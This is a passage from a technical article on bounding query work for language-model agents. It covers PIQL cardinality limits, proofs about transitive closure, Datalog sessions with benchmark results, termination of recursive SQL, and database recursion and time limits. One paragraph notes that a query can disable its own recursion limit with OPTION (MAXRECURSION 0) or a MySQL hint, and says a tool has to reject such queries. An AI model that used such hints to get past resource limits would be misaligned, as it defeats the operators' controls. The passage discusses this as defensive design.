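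The errors grow with the number of joins. Zhang and colleagues tested 400 queries that search for patterns in a network, each using 11 to 28 copies of the network's table of connections. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, predicted one row for every query, which was too low by a factor of ten million to a hundred million. DuckDB, another database, overestimated, sometimes by a factor of more than a trillion. A tool that relied on PostgreSQL's estimates would have accepted all 400 queries as tiny. Estimates can still help a tool warn a model that a query looks resource-intensive, but they can't guarantee a maximum size for the answer.

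### Limits that don't grow with the database

All the bounds so far can rise as the tables grow, so a query that is safe today may exceed the threshold next year. But rules about the data give some queries a fixed limit. Suppose a shop allows at most 50 orders per customer and 20 products per order. A query for everything that one named customer has ordered then returns at most 50 × 20 = 1,000 rows, however many customers the shop has.

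In *PIQL*, Armbrust, Curtis and colleagues (2011) built a query system around such rules. They call a query scale-independent if it still meets its performance target as the database grows. Database theorists use the term "bounded evaluation" for a related idea, answering a query by reading an amount of data that depends only on the query and the declared limits. In PIQL, a developer declares a limit in a table's definition. For example, `CARDINALITY LIMIT 100 (ownerUserId)` means that no user may have more than 100 subscriptions.

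Before running a query, PIQL's compiler looks for a plan in which every request to the stored data has a fixed limit. A condition that specifies a table's whole primary key, the columns that identify each row, can match at most one row. A condition on a column with a declared limit can match at most that many rows. The compiler chooses a plan with these limits even when an unbounded one would be faster. If there is no such plan, it rejects the query and shows the developer which part needs a limit.

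One of the test queries fetches the ten most recent posts from all the accounts a user follows. With a limit of 100 subscriptions, the system reads at most 100 subscriptions and 1,000 posts, ten from each account. Without that limit, the compiler would reject the query.

These limits are more reliable than statistics because the database enforces them. It has to refuse the customer's 51st order, so the business must be able to accept the limit. Armbrust and colleagues mention that Facebook allowed 5,000 friends, far more than most people have, and that some users with more than 3,000 complained of slow responses. The system also needs an index for each lookup. Without one, finding one customer's 50 orders could mean reading every order in the table.

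This approach suits an agent's questions about one customer, order or product. It excludes many questions an analyst would ask, such as which customers live in Oslo, unless someone can declare a sensible maximum number of customers per city. PIQL also rejects a count of all customers, because the work grows with the table even though the answer is a single number.

### Limiting the rows returned doesn't limit the work

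A cap of 50 returned rows keeps a large answer from filling the model's context, but it may do little to protect the database. Armbrust and colleagues point out that SQL's LIMIT clause restricts the size of the final result but not of the intermediate results. On the hub tables, a database that finishes the first join before starting the second builds more than a million rows, even with the 50-row cap.

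A query with an empty answer can take more work. Suppose the query combines the five copies of the 1,000-row table under a condition that no combination meets, and the optimizer doesn't recognize that the condition is impossible. The database may then check all 10^15 combinations while looking for a first row to return, so the 50-row limit never takes effect. An output bound of zero would be correct for this query, but it couldn't be used to predict how much work the database does.

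Splitting a large answer into pages can also create extra work. A common method uses SQL's OFFSET clause to skip the rows the agent has already seen, but the database still has to produce those rows each time. To fetch rows 100,001 to 100,050, it may produce 100,050 rows and discard all but the last 50. PIQL instead stores the last key it returned and continues from there.

To limit the work, a tool has to bound every intermediate result in the plan that the database will use, which may not follow the order of the query's text. A tool that can't inspect or control the plan can still use an output bound to reject queries whose answers might be too large, but it also needs a cap on time and memory to stop queries that do too much work but return small answers.

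## Does transitive closure remove the guarantees?

Suppose a user asks for everyone who works under Ada, at any level. In the example tables, the answer is the other four people. To answer such questions in general, the agent needs the transitive closure of Manages, which contains every pair linked by a chain of one or more steps. In this example, the closure contains the four original rows plus (1, 4) and (1, 5).

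No single query in classical relational algebra computes the transitive closure of every table. But a tool could add transitive closure as a seventh operator and still keep all three guarantees, as long as relations contain no duplicates and queries create no new values.

### Why the six operators cannot express it

A query that follows a chain by joining copies of a table can follow only as many links as it has copies. Libkin's *Expressive Power of SQL* gives the example of a table of flights, where joining two copies finds the pairs of cities one stop apart and joining three finds those two stops apart. Similarly, a query written for ten levels of management misses anyone at the eleventh.

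The argument so far doesn't rule out a cleverer query that uses difference to get around the problem. The proof does, using a property called locality. The neighborhood of radius r around a value consists of all values within r steps of it in either direction, and the rows that connect them. Any classical query has an equivalent logical formula, and the formula's depth p is the number of "there exists" and "for every" phrases nested inside one another. *Topics in Logic and Complexity* (Dawar, 2010) gives a version of William Hanf's theorem that a yes-or-no formula of depth p has the same answer on two databases if every kind of neighborhood of radius 3^p occurs equally often in both.

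Dawar applies this to two databases, one with a single cycle of 4r + 6 nodes and the other with two separate cycles of 2r + 3 nodes each. For p = 3, the radius r is 27, so the single cycle has 114 nodes and the other two have 57 each. In both databases, the neighborhood of every node is a path of 55 nodes, with 27 on each side of that node. The 57-node cycles are long enough to keep the ends of the path apart. Each database has 114 such neighborhoods, so every formula of depth 3 has the same answer on both.

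If some classical query computed the closure, subtracting its result from the set of all pairs of nodes would give the pairs that no chain connects. The single cycle has no such pairs, since every node reaches every node, including itself, but the two cycles have many. A classical query could then test whether any pair is unconnected, and its answers would differ on the two databases. But its formula has some fixed depth, and for any depth, sufficiently long cycles make the answers equal. This contradiction shows that no classical query can compute the closure.

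The factor of 3 in the radius comes from a game that logicians use to prove Hanf's theorem. In each round, a player called Spoiler picks a node in either database, and a player called Duplicator picks one in the other. Duplicator loses if rows connect the chosen nodes differently in the two databases. If Duplicator can always survive p rounds, no formula of depth p distinguishes the databases. After k rounds, Duplicator keeps the neighborhoods of radius 3^(p−k) around the chosen nodes identical. If Spoiler then picks a node within 2 × 3^(p−k−1) steps of an earlier choice, the neighborhood of radius 3^(p−k−1) around the new node lies inside the region that already matches, so Duplicator picks the corresponding node. If Spoiler picks a node farther away, Duplicator picks any node with the same kind of neighborhood that is also far from the earlier choices.

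*Game-based Notions of Locality over Finite Models* (Arenas, Barceló and Libkin, 2008) gives a more direct example, which here becomes a long chain of managers. Person a is d steps from one end of the chain, and person b is d steps from the other. If the chain has more than 4d + 1 steps, their neighborhoods of radius d have the same structure and don't touch. A query whose answer depends only on those neighborhoods must return both (a, b) and (b, a) or neither, although only one of the two is the other's indirect boss.

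These arguments assume that queries compare values only for equality, but relational algebra still can't compute transitive closure when queries can also use "<". Dawar links each number in a list to the one two places later, and links the last two back to the first two. Five numbers form one cycle, 1→3→5→2→4→1, while six form two, 1→3→5→1 and 2→4→6→2. A query with "<" can build these links. If it could also compute their closure, it could test whether a list has an even length, and logicians have proved that no such query can do this.

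Database researchers usually cite Aho and Ullman (1979), *The Universality of Data Retrieval Languages*, for this limit. The paper proposed adding a fixpoint operator, which applies a rule repeatedly until the result stops changing. Logicians had most of the proof earlier. Hanf published the original theorem in 1965, and Vardi (2016), in *Finite Model Theory*, lists a 1975 paper by Ronald Fagin among the field's founding results. Fagin proved that even a richer logic, with existential quantifiers over sets of nodes, cannot express that a graph is connected. Libkin calls the limit on relational algebra a "folk result" and warns that proving it for the algebra doesn't prove it for SQL, which also has aggregates.

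### Closure as a seventh operator

The standard way to compute a closure is semi-naive evaluation, which *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) credits to Bancilhon and Ramakrishnan. For a two-column relation R, it works as follows:

1. Copy R into two relations, the result T and the list of new pairs Δ.
2. Join Δ with R. Wherever Δ contains (x, z) and R contains (z, y), form the pair (x, y).
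3. Remove duplicates and all pairs that are already in T. The remaining pairs become the new Δ.
4. If Δ is empty, return T. Otherwise, add Δ to T and go back to step 2.

On Manages, T starts with four pairs. The first round joins (1, 3) with (3, 4) and (3, 5) to form (1, 4) and (1, 5). The second round adds no pairs because neither Dina nor Eli manages anyone, so the algorithm returns six pairs.

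Joining only the new pairs is enough. Suppose the shortest chain from x to y has k + 1 steps, and z is the last stop before y. Then the shortest chain from x to z has k steps, so (x, z) was new in the previous round.

The algorithm always stops. Each round either adds at least one pair to T or ends the loop, and nothing removes a pair. If R contains d different values, there are only d² possible pairs, so the loop runs for at most d² rounds. Even d rounds are enough, because the shortest chain between two values has at most d steps. Each round also finishes, because it consists of a join, a projection, a difference and a union on finite relations. None of these operators writes to the database.

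The size of the answer is also bounded. Fattebert, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Size Bound-Adorned Datalog*, observe that the closure of a table with N rows has at most N² rows, because each pair takes its first value from one row of the table and its second value from one row. For Manages the bound is 16. Counting the different values in each column lowers it to eight, since there are two bosses and four workers. A tool can therefore treat closure like any other operator when it calculates a bound from the leaves of a query upwards. However many closures are nested, the bound need not exceed d², because a two-column relation never has more rows than that.

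A chain of 1,000 nodes shows how large a closure can get. Its table has 999 rows, one for each step. Adding a single row that links the last node to the first turns the chain into a cycle and doubles the size of the answer:

| | Chain | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the table | 999 | 1,000 |
| Pairs added in round 1 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Pairs added in round 500 | 499 | 1,000 |
| Rounds, including the last, empty one | 999 | 1,000 |
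| Pairs in the closure | 499,500 | 1,000,000 |

In the chain, the first node reaches 999 others, the second reaches 998, and so on down to 1, for a total of 499,500 pairs. In the cycle, every node reaches all 1,000 nodes, including itself. The loop still stops, because after 999 rounds every pair the join produces is already in T. If the algorithm kept duplicates and skipped the check against T, it would go around the cycle forever, as SQL's recursion can.

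Semi-naive evaluation also does far less work than the simpler method of joining all of T with R in every round. On the chain, its joins form 498,501 pairs in total, while the simpler method would form 332,334,000 to reach the same answer. On tables where nodes have many connections, semi-naive evaluation can form the same pair in many ways, but the total never exceeds d × N.

### Recursion in Datalog

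Transitive closure is only one kind of recursion, and Datalog's if-then rules can express many others. The closure of Manages takes two rules:

```
under(x, y) :- manages(x, y).
under(x, y) :- under(x, z), manages(z, y).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The first rule puts every row of `Manages` into a new relation, `under`. The second rule extends each chain by one step, and it is recursive because `under` appears on both sides of the sign. In pure Datalog, rules contain no arithmetic and no negation, and every variable to the left of the sign must also appear to the right. A rule can therefore only copy existing values.

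Every pure Datalog program finishes, for the same reason that transitive closure does. The d^a limit on rows applies to every derived relation, and each round either adds at least one row or ends the evaluation. A program with three derived relations of two columns each, on a database with 1,000 values, can derive at most three million rows.

For a fixed program, the running time is polynomial in the size of the database. A rule with v variables has at most d^v ways to assign values to them. Semi-naive evaluation uses each assignment only once, in the round after the last row it needs appears. The recursive rule for `under` has three variables, so it has at most d³ assignments, or one billion for 1,000 values.

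The d^a limit on the size of a derived relation is often far too high, and Fattebert and colleagues show how to lower it. Suppose a route table identifies each place by three columns, such as airport, terminal and gate. Its closure has six columns, so with 1,000 distinct values the limit is 1,000^6 = 10^18 rows. But each route in the closure takes its start from one row of the table and its end from the same row or another, so if the table has 10,000 rows, the closure has at most 10,000² = 10^8 rows.

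Their method bounds the number of rows that any pure Datalog program can derive. It tracks which columns of the original tables supply the values in each derived row and discards the intermediate values, leaving finitely many patterns. The width w is the number of original rows needed to supply all the values in a derived row. If no table has more than N rows, the derived relation has at most f × N^w rows, where f depends only on the program. For transitive closure, w is 2.

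The factor f can be enormous when a model is free to write any program. The following rules count in binary:

```
counter(0, 0, 0).
counter(x, y, 1) :- counter(x, y, 0).
counter(x, 1, 0) :- counter(x, 0, 1).
counter(1, 0, 0) :- counter(0, 1, 1).
```

The program derives 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111, one row per round. A version with 50 columns needs only 50 rules and a starting fact, but it derives 2^50 rows, which is more than a quadrillion. It doesn't read any tables, so the size of the database makes no difference. The program finishes in principle, and its output bound is exact, but a tool would have to reject it. A limit on the number of columns would be enough to do that.

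Some recursive rules can be rewritten as relational algebra queries. In an example that Fattebert and colleagues take from a textbook, people buy what they like, and trendy people also buy whatever anyone else buys. The second rule refers to itself, but applying it once gives the full answer, so a union and a join can replace the recursion. No algorithm can decide for every program whether such a replacement exists. Their procedure finds the replacement whenever there is one, but it runs forever on other programs unless it has a memory limit.

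Recursion makes queries harder to speed up with more processors. In theory, a fixed classical query needs only a constant number of parallel steps. According to *Evaluating Datalog over Semirings* (2024), programs in which each rule uses recursion at most once, such as closure, still divide well among processors. But some fixed Datalog programs are P-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Most theorists expect that such problems cannot be solved much faster in parallel.

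Pure Datalog has no counterpart to difference, so an agent can't use it to ask who does not work under Ada. Adding negation without restrictions could bring back loops that never settle, like the one that keeps replacing T with {0, 1} − T. The usual solution is to divide the rules into layers and let a rule negate only relations that earlier layers have completed. To answer the question about Ada, the tool first computes the relation `under`, then subtracts it from the list of people. Each layer finishes before the next begins, so the whole program finishes. Layered Datalog can express both closure and every classical query.

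According to Fagin, Immerman and Vardi independently proved that when a database's values have an order, first-order logic with a fixpoint operator can express exactly the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. First-order logic without that operator corresponds to classical queries, so adding recursion through fixpoints makes many more questions possible, but none that require exponential time as the database grows.

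### Agents with a Datalog session

In *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt*, Pinheiro (2026) gave language models pure Datalog as their query tool. The tool keeps a session open between calls. The agent sends rules and a query, and the tool compares the rules with those it already holds, updates the derived rows and returns the answer with a summary of what changed. If a rule fails a check, the tool rejects the whole submission with an error message and leaves the session unchanged.

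The Datalog engine accepts at most three terms in an atom and five variables in a rule, and one check enforces these limits. An atom is a single statement such as `under(x, y)`, and its terms are the variables and constants in brackets. With d distinct values, a derived relation can have at most d³ rows, and a rule at most d⁵ assignments of values to its variables, whatever the model writes. These limits rule out the 50-column counter, but they are still very loose, since 1,000 values allow 10¹⁵ assignments for a single rule.

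The agents answered 23 questions about three collections of facts:

- **University:** 336,130 facts from a standard benchmark, with 99 rules and 12 questions.
- **Follows:** 921 facts about 300 accounts in a generated social network, with three rules and four questions.
- **Family:** 453 facts about 159 people over six generations, with nine rules and seven questions.

Six questions needed only a lookup, 14 needed joins, and three needed recursive rules of their own. Pinheiro posed each question in Datalog, SQL, Python and SPARQL, a query language for data of this kind. In one version, the agent could query all the facts that the rules imply. In the other, it had only the original facts and also had to write the rules itself. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered each question three times with its thinking mode on and three times with it off, for 69 answers per setting. A small open model, LFM3-1.7B,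 answered each question once. The table shows the number of exactly correct answers, with the version that supplied all implied facts first:

| Language | Haiku, thinking (of 69) | Haiku, no thinking (of 69) | LFM3-1.7B (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog | 66; 65 | 62; 60 | 12; 9 |
| SQL | 69; 66 | 69; 63 | 12; 12 |
| SPARQL | 67; 67 | 66; 55 | 9; 8 |
| Python | 68; 67 | 69; 67 | 9; 9 |

With thinking on, Datalog got one to three fewer answers right than each of the other languages, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The test was too small to rule out a real disadvantage, since the confidence intervals extend as far as 11.6 percentage points. The small model solved recursive questions only in Datalog, where it succeeded in three of six attempts, compared with none of 18 in the other languages. This difference is based on only three questions.

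Pinheiro also tested series of questions in which later questions could reuse relations from earlier ones. When the tool kept all the agent's rules, the two models tested, Haiku and the larger Claude Opus 5.5, reused an earlier relation in 179 of 180 cases. With SQL or Python, Haiku did so in only 2 of 288 cases, even though it could have stored tables or variables. All these agents answered every question correctly, but they differed in speed. On a larger version of the university data, with 13.4 million facts, Haiku took a median of 31 seconds to answer a series of seven questions with Datalog, 48 with SQL and 56 with Python. Opus stored tables in SQL and was about as fast with it as with Datalog.

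### A guaranteed end can still be slow

One university question asked which authors a given person was connected to through chains of co-authorship. Haiku wrote rules that started from that person in ten of its twelve Datalog sessions. In the other two, it wrote rules for every author's chains and then picked out that person's. Both versions are valid, finish and give the right answer.

The difference is easy to see in Manages. These rules find everyone under Ada without computing the rest of the closure:

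```
underAda(y) :- manages(1, y).
underAda(y) :- underAda(x), manages(x, y).
```

The relation has one column, so it has at most d rows instead of d². On the 1,000-node cycle, starting from one node gives 1,000 rows, while the full closure has a million.

When Pinheiro ran the agents' programs on the 13.4 million facts, the co-authorship question took a median of 0.34 seconds. In one of the two sessions that used the full closure, deriving the closure took 18.4 seconds. The tool kept the closure for other questions, but the next two were slower in that session, taking 0.18 and 0.24 seconds compared with medians of 0.05 and 0.03 seconds over all twelve sessions. Including the time the model spent writing, the whole series took 45 and 51 seconds in the two sessions with the full closure, and between 25 and 37 seconds in the other ten.

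The agents had written their programs on the small version of the data, where the extra work was barely noticeable. In a separate test, a program that derived every author's chains from scratch took 0.33 seconds on that version and 36.3 seconds on the large one, about 110 times as long. The social network grew in a similar way. With 100 times as many communities, it had 92,000 facts and 30,000 accounts, and the relation listing which accounts can reach which others had 18.3 million pairs. The d² limit for 30,000 accounts is 900 million pairs, so a tool relying on it might reject the query even though the limit is 49 times the size of the actual answer. If the tool accepted the query, it would still need a cap on time and memory, as it would for a large join.

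## When can a recursive SQL query run forever?

SQL has no closure operator, so an agent that writes SQL has to follow chains with WITH RECURSIVE, a clause that lets a query read its own earlier output. A carefully written recursive query computes a closure and stops, but one that keeps duplicates or creates new values can run forever. Winand's *Infinite Recursion Guards* states that no other construct in the main part of the SQL standard can make a query run forever. Recursion itself doesn't write to the tables, so it can break only the guarantees about termination and answer size.

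### How WITH RECURSIVE works

This query finds everyone under Ada:

```
WITH RECURSIVE under_ada(id) AS (
  SELECT worker FROM Manages WHERE boss = 1
  UNION
  SELECT m.worker FROM under_ada AS u JOIN Manages AS m ON m.boss = u.id
)
SELECT id FROM under_ada
```

The part before UNION runs once, and the part after it runs repeatedly. PostgreSQL's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)* gives the procedure:

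1. Run the first part and drop duplicate rows. Put the remaining rows in the result, and also in a temporary working table.
2. Run the recursive part, reading the working table wherever the query mentions `under_ada`.
3. Drop duplicates and all rows that are already in the result. Add the remaining rows to the result and make them the new working table.
4. If the working table is empty, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

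The working table contains 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, then nothing, so the answer is people 2, 3, 4 and 5. This is semi-naive evaluation, with the working table as the list of new rows. If the query uses UNION ALL instead of UNION, the database skips the duplicate checks in steps 1 and 3.

Because each round reads only the newest rows, the recursive part can safely refer to itself only once. In *Language-Integrated Recursive Queries*, Herlihy, Shaikhha and colleagues (2025) took the chain 0→1→2→3 and ran a closure query that joins the recursive relation with itself. PostgreSQL 15 and DuckDB 1.2 returned five pairs instead of six, without an error. The first round forms (0, 2) and (1, 3). The second round reads only those two pairs, which don't connect, so the query stops before it finds (0, 3). PostgreSQL has a check meant to reject such queries, but it is easy to bypass by wrapping one of the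 references in a subquery.

### Kept duplicates

Suppose a table called Link has two rows, (1, 2) and (2, 1), in columns a and b. This query looks for everything reachable from 1:

```
WITH RECURSIVE reach(id) AS (
  SELECT b FROM Link WHERE a = 1
  UNION ALL
  SELECT l.b FROM reach AS r JOIN Link AS l ON l.a = r.id
)
SELECT id FROM reach
```

| Round | Working table with UNION ALL | Working table with UNION |
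|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | empty, so the query ends |
| 3 | 1 | |
| 4 | 2 | |

Only two different rows exist, but with UNION ALL the database doesn't check for duplicates, so the query keeps producing the same two rows. One bad record can cause this. If someone enters Dina as Ada's boss, Manages contains a cycle, and a UNION ALL query that used to finish now runs forever.

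On data without cycles, a recursive query with UNION ALL ends, but it returns one row for every path. For example, a diamond of four nodes has two routes from top to bottom. If 30 diamonds are joined so that the bottom of each is the top of the next, the chain has 91 nodes and 120 edges. Each diamond doubles the number of routes, so a closure query with UNION ALL returns the pair of end nodes 2^30 times, or over a billion rows. With UNION, the closure can't exceed 91² = 8,281 pairs, and here it has 4,065.

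A tool that changes every UNION ALL to UNION can make a correct query return a wrong number, because some queries need duplicate rows. For example, PostgreSQL's manual uses UNION ALL in a query that adds up the parts in a product. Suppose a cabinet has a left door and a right door, each door has one hinge, and each hinge takes four screws. The query produces the row (screw, hinge, 4) twice and gets a total of eight screws. With UNION, the database would drop one of the two rows and report four.

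### New values

Removing duplicates doesn't stop a counter:

```
WITH RECURSIVE counter(n) AS (
  SELECT 1
  UNION
  SELECT n + 1 FROM counter
)
SELECT n FROM counter
```

The working table contains 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Every row is new, so UNION removes nothing. A 32-bit integer overflows after about two billion rounds and the query ends with an error, but strings and larger number types let a query run much longer.

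The same addition occurs in sensible queries. A user who wants to know how many levels below Ada each person is would naturally add a column that starts at 1 and grows by 1 in each round. On Link, such a query produces (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (1, 4) and so on, where the second number is the depth. Every row is new because the depth keeps growing, even though the nodes repeat. Herlihy and colleagues saw this with a shortest-path query, which adds up distances along each route. On data with cycles, it didn't finish in DuckDB, PostgreSQL or SQLite, even though it removed duplicates.

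Creating new values can also prevent an endless loop. Another of their queries used UNION ALL but kept a list of the nodes on each route, or a string where the database had no lists, and skipped any node already on the route. It finished on all four databases they tested, with or without cycles in the data. A rule against new values would reject this query along with the ones that can run forever.

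A recursive query also ends if it has a counter with a fixed limit. If the recursive part includes `WHERE depth < 20`, the depth column can only hold the numbers 1 to 20. With UNION and d different nodes, the result has at most 20 × d rows. This limit is often enough for an agent, since few companies have 20 levels of management.

### Steps that delete rows

With UNION and no new values, WITH RECURSIVE must end because its result only grows. A loop that replaces a relation on each pass, like the earlier one with {0, 1} − T, can run forever. Programmers can write such loops in the procedural languages that many databases offer alongside SQL:

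```
T := empty
repeat
  T := SELECT DISTINCT b FROM Link WHERE a NOT IN T
until T stops changing
```

Whether the loop ends depends on the data. On Link, T is empty at first, so the first pass puts both 1 and 2 into it. By the second pass, every value of a is in T, so T becomes empty again. T then alternates between {1, 2} and the empty set forever. On Manages, with boss and worker as the two columns, the same loop produces {2, 3, 4, 5}, then {2, 3}, then {2, 3} again, so it stops.

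A tool can detect this kind of endless loop. If T has one column and there are d possible values, T has at most 2^d possible states, and each state determines the next. If T changes and later returns to an earlier state, the loop can never settle. The tool can save a copy of T after passes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeping only the latest copy, and compare each new T with it. This needs memory for only one extra relation. When the tool finds that T has left the saved state and returned to it, it can report that the loop has no final answer. This may take a very long time, though. Given a table that puts 50 values in order, a loop can use T as a 50-digit binary counter and go through 2^50 states before repeating any of them.

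The SQL standard restricts subqueries and aggregates that read the recursive relation, to keep such steps out of recursive queries. *Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic* (2020), which formally defines SQL's recursion, notes that these restrictions rule out many common queries that would never end. They still allow the cycle with UNION ALL and the counter.

### Recursion with new values can run any program

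Some recursive queries do more than count. They can simulate a cyclic tag system, a simple computer that works on a string of 0s and 1s and cycles through a short list of words. At each step, it deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was 1, adds the current word to the end. It then moves to the next word, and it stops when the string is empty. With a suitable list and starting string, a cyclic tag system can simulate any computer program.

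One recursive query can run all of them. The table `words` lists each word with its number k and the number of the word that follows:

```
WITH RECURSIVE run(step, k, tape) AS (
  SELECT 0, 0, '1'
  UNION
  SELECT run.step + 1, w.next_k,
         substr(run.tape, 2) ||
         CASE WHEN run.tape LIKE '1%' THEN w.word ELSE '' END
  FROM run JOIN words AS w ON w.k = run.k
  WHERE run.tape <> ''
)
SELECT * FROM run
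```

The expression `substr(run.tape, 2)` is the string without its first symbol, and `||` joins two strings. If word 0 is "10" and word 1 is "0", the query ends after five rows:

| step | k | tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | (empty) |

If word 1 is "1" instead of "0", the tape goes through 1, 10, 01 and 1, and the system returns to its starting state at step 4, so the query never ends. UNION doesn't catch the repetition because the step number is different each time. If both words are "11", the tape grows by one symbol at every step and no state repeats, so even a check for repeated states wouldn't stop the query.

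A language that can run any program in this way is Turing complete. The query ends exactly when the simulated program stops, so an algorithm that could tell whether any given recursive query ends could also tell whether any given program stops, and no algorithm can do that for every program. Krötzsch attributes Turing completeness to functions such as addition, which extend the active domain, and concludes that every implementation of recursive SQL allows queries that never end.

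A checker can still accept only queries that it can prove safe, but it will then reject some harmless ones. Herlihy and colleagues built such a checker into TyQL, a library for writing queries in the programming language Scala. It checks six properties before a query reaches the database. Three rule out the causes of endless recursion by requiring the query to remove duplicates, create no new values and use only steps where adding input never removes output. The other three prevent errors and incomplete results, so a query with all six properties always finishes with the right answer.

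TyQL was tested on 16 queries from published work and open-source code, all chosen because they broke at least one rule. One query finds a person's descendants in a given generation and adds 1 to a counter for each generation. It ran correctly on all four databases, but TyQL rejects it unless the programmer turns off the rule against new values. *Raqlet* (2025), a compiler that translates recursive queries between languages, also analyses queries in advance and warns the user if one may not terminate.

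### Query languages in order of power

The languages so far form a sequence, in which each can express every query of the ones before it:

| Language | Does every query finish? | Cost of a fixed query as the data grows |
|---|---|---|
| Relational algebra | yes | polynomial time, and easy to divide among processors |
| Algebra with transitive closure | yes | polynomial time, and still fairly easy to divide |
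| Datalog with layered negation | yes | polynomial time, sometimes hard to divide |
| Algebra with while-loops | no, but a tool can detect every endless loop | polynomial memory, possibly exponential time |
| While-loops with new values | no, and no algorithm can detect every endless loop | no limit |

The fourth language in the table no longer guarantees that queries terminate, and the fifth also has no limit on memory. Recursive SQL that uses UNION and creates no new values can express no more than Datalog can, as long as the query obeys the standard's restrictions. With arithmetic or string functions, recursive SQL belongs in the last row.

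Relational algebra with while-loops still can't express some simple queries, such as whether a table of unordered values has an even number of rows. A query that can only compare values for equality can't single out one row, so the program can't find the answer by removing rows one at a time. According to *Highly Expressive Languages*, adding integer variables doesn't help, even though they can carry out any computation on numbers. The program can find the answer if it can put new values into its relations or, as in Chandra and Harel's language QL, add columns to them. Either way, it can build every possible ordering of the data and solve the problem separately for each. This method can express every computable query, but it takes too much computation to be practical, since even ten values have 3,628,800 orderings.

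Many questions need much less than general recursion. SPARQL has a built-in operator for following chains of any length. Krötzsch notes that queries using it always end if they have enough time and memory, because the operator works on sets. In early 2018, about 20% of the SPARQL queries sent to Wikidata, a large public database, used such an operator. SQL's designers chose general recursion instead, which leaves it to each database system to protect against queries that run forever.

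### What four database systems do about endless recursion

| | PostgreSQL | MySQL | SQL Server | SQLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows UNION before the recursive part | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Has a CYCLE clause | yes, since version 14 | no | no | no |
| Default limit on recursion depth | none | 1,000 | 100 | none |

If a recursive query creates no new values, UNION guarantees that it ends with a complete answer, and the d^a limit on rows applies. This remedy isn't available in SQL Server, which allows only UNION ALL before the recursive part, according to Microsoft's *WITH common_table_expression (Transact-SQL)*. SQLite's *The WITH Clause* recommends UNION when the data may contain cycles but otherwise prefers UNION ALL, because UNION has to keep every earlier row to check for duplicates. Preferring UNION ALL is reasonable for a programmer who knows the data has no cycles, but a model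 usually doesn't have that information.

The SQL standard's `CYCLE` clause automates remembering each route. With `CYCLE id SET is_cycle USING path`, the database records the ids on each route in `path` and stops following a route when it returns to one of them. The row that closes the cycle stays in the result, but `is_cycle` marks it so the query can filter it out. Winand's *cycle* lists PostgreSQL 14 to 18 as supporting the clause.

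The query then ends even if it counts levels, provided the column named in the clause gets no new values. Its answer can be very large, because the clause removes repeated nodes within a route but keeps separate routes to the same node. If 20 nodes all link to one another, more than 10^17 routes start from any one of them without visiting a node twice, while UNION would return 20 rows. The clause doesn't shrink the answer for the 30 diamonds, because they contain no cycle.

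A depth limit stops a recursive query with an error once it exceeds a set number of levels. The default is 1,000 levels in MySQL (*WITH (Common Table Expressions)*) and 100 in SQL Server. Some legitimate queries need more. For example, Guzman (2024) describes a built-in report in Microsoft's management program that fails when a chain of database sessions waiting for one another is more than 100 deep.

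A depth limit also does little to control the size of the result. The 30 diamonds need only about 60 levels, so neither default prevents the billion copies of one pair. If two nodes each link to themselves and to each other, a UNION ALL query doubles its rows in every round, and MySQL would run out of storage long before level 1,000.

An agent may also raise or remove the limit. MySQL's *A new simple way to figure out why your recursive CTE is running away* shows that when MySQL stops a query, the error message includes a suggestion to raise the maximum. The article warns that a higher limit doesn't help if the query is wrong, but a model receives only the message. In SQL Server, a query can turn off its own limit by ending with `OPTION (MAXRECURSION 0)`, and in MySQL, a query can include a hint that raises the limit to more than four billion. A tool that relies on these limits has to reject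 queries that change them.

In MySQL and SQLite, a LIMIT clause inside the recursive query stops the recursion after a given number of rows. The query then ends without an error, but the answer may be incomplete. MySQL's *WL#12534*, the design note for this feature, describes the result as any N rows, no matter which. If the limit is 10,000 rows, an agent that asks for everyone under Ada and gets 10,000 names can't tell whether any are missing unless the tool adds a warning.

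A LIMIT outside the recursive part is less reliable. PostgreSQL computes only as many recursive rows as the outer query fetches, so `SELECT n FROM counter LIMIT 100` ends. Its manual advises against depending on this, because a sort or join in the outer query usually makes PostgreSQL fetch all the recursive rows. A tool that adds `LIMIT 50` to every query would stop `SELECT n FROM counter`, but `SELECT n FROM counter ORDER BY n DESC` would keep running.

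**Time limits.** A time limit stops any query that runs too long, including one that would eventually finish. PostgreSQL has `statement_timeout` and MySQL has `max_execution_time`, but both are off by default. With SQL Server, the program that sends the query normally sets the timeout, and with SQLite, the program running the query has to interrupt it. The agent gets an error instead of an answer and can't tell from the error whether the query was endless or only slow. If the tool requires UNION and rules out new values, the agent knows the query would have ended, so it makes sense to start from a single person or ask about fewer levels.

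## What do aggregates change?

If a tool adds aggregates to the six operators, all three guarantees still hold: queries finish, the number of rows in an answer is bounded, and the database stays unchanged. But most aggregates create new values, which can be very long, and a limit on returned rows is no longer a good guide to how many rows the database reads.

SQL's five standard aggregates are COUNT, SUM, AVG, MIN and MAX. A GROUP BY clause applies them to each group of rows separately. This query returns (Oslo, 3) and (Bergen, 2):

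```
SELECT city, COUNT(*) AS people FROM Person GROUP BY city
```

### The guarantees one at a time

To compute an aggregate, the database goes through the input once and keeps a running value for each group. COUNT adds 1 for each row, MAX keeps the larger of the running value and the new one, and AVG keeps a sum and a count and divides the sum by the count at the end. This takes m updates for m rows, so the induction that proved termination for the six operators also covers these aggregates. The standard aggregates don't write to tables. An aggregate programmed by the database's owner could loop forever or write to a table, as could a function in a selection condition.

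The n^k bound on rows also holds with aggregates, because GROUP BY can't form more groups than there are input rows, and an aggregate without GROUP BY returns a single row. The bound can still be large, since grouping ten million people by id returns ten million rows.

Aggregates need duplicate values but not duplicate rows. If two people each earn 40,000, the total is 80,000. A query that first projects the table onto salary under set semantics keeps only one 40,000 and returns half the correct total without raising an error. Libkin avoids this by keeping relations as sets while the aggregate reads its column from the complete rows. The rows (1, 40000) and (2, 40000) are different, so both count. A tool can do the same and keep set semantics everywhere else.

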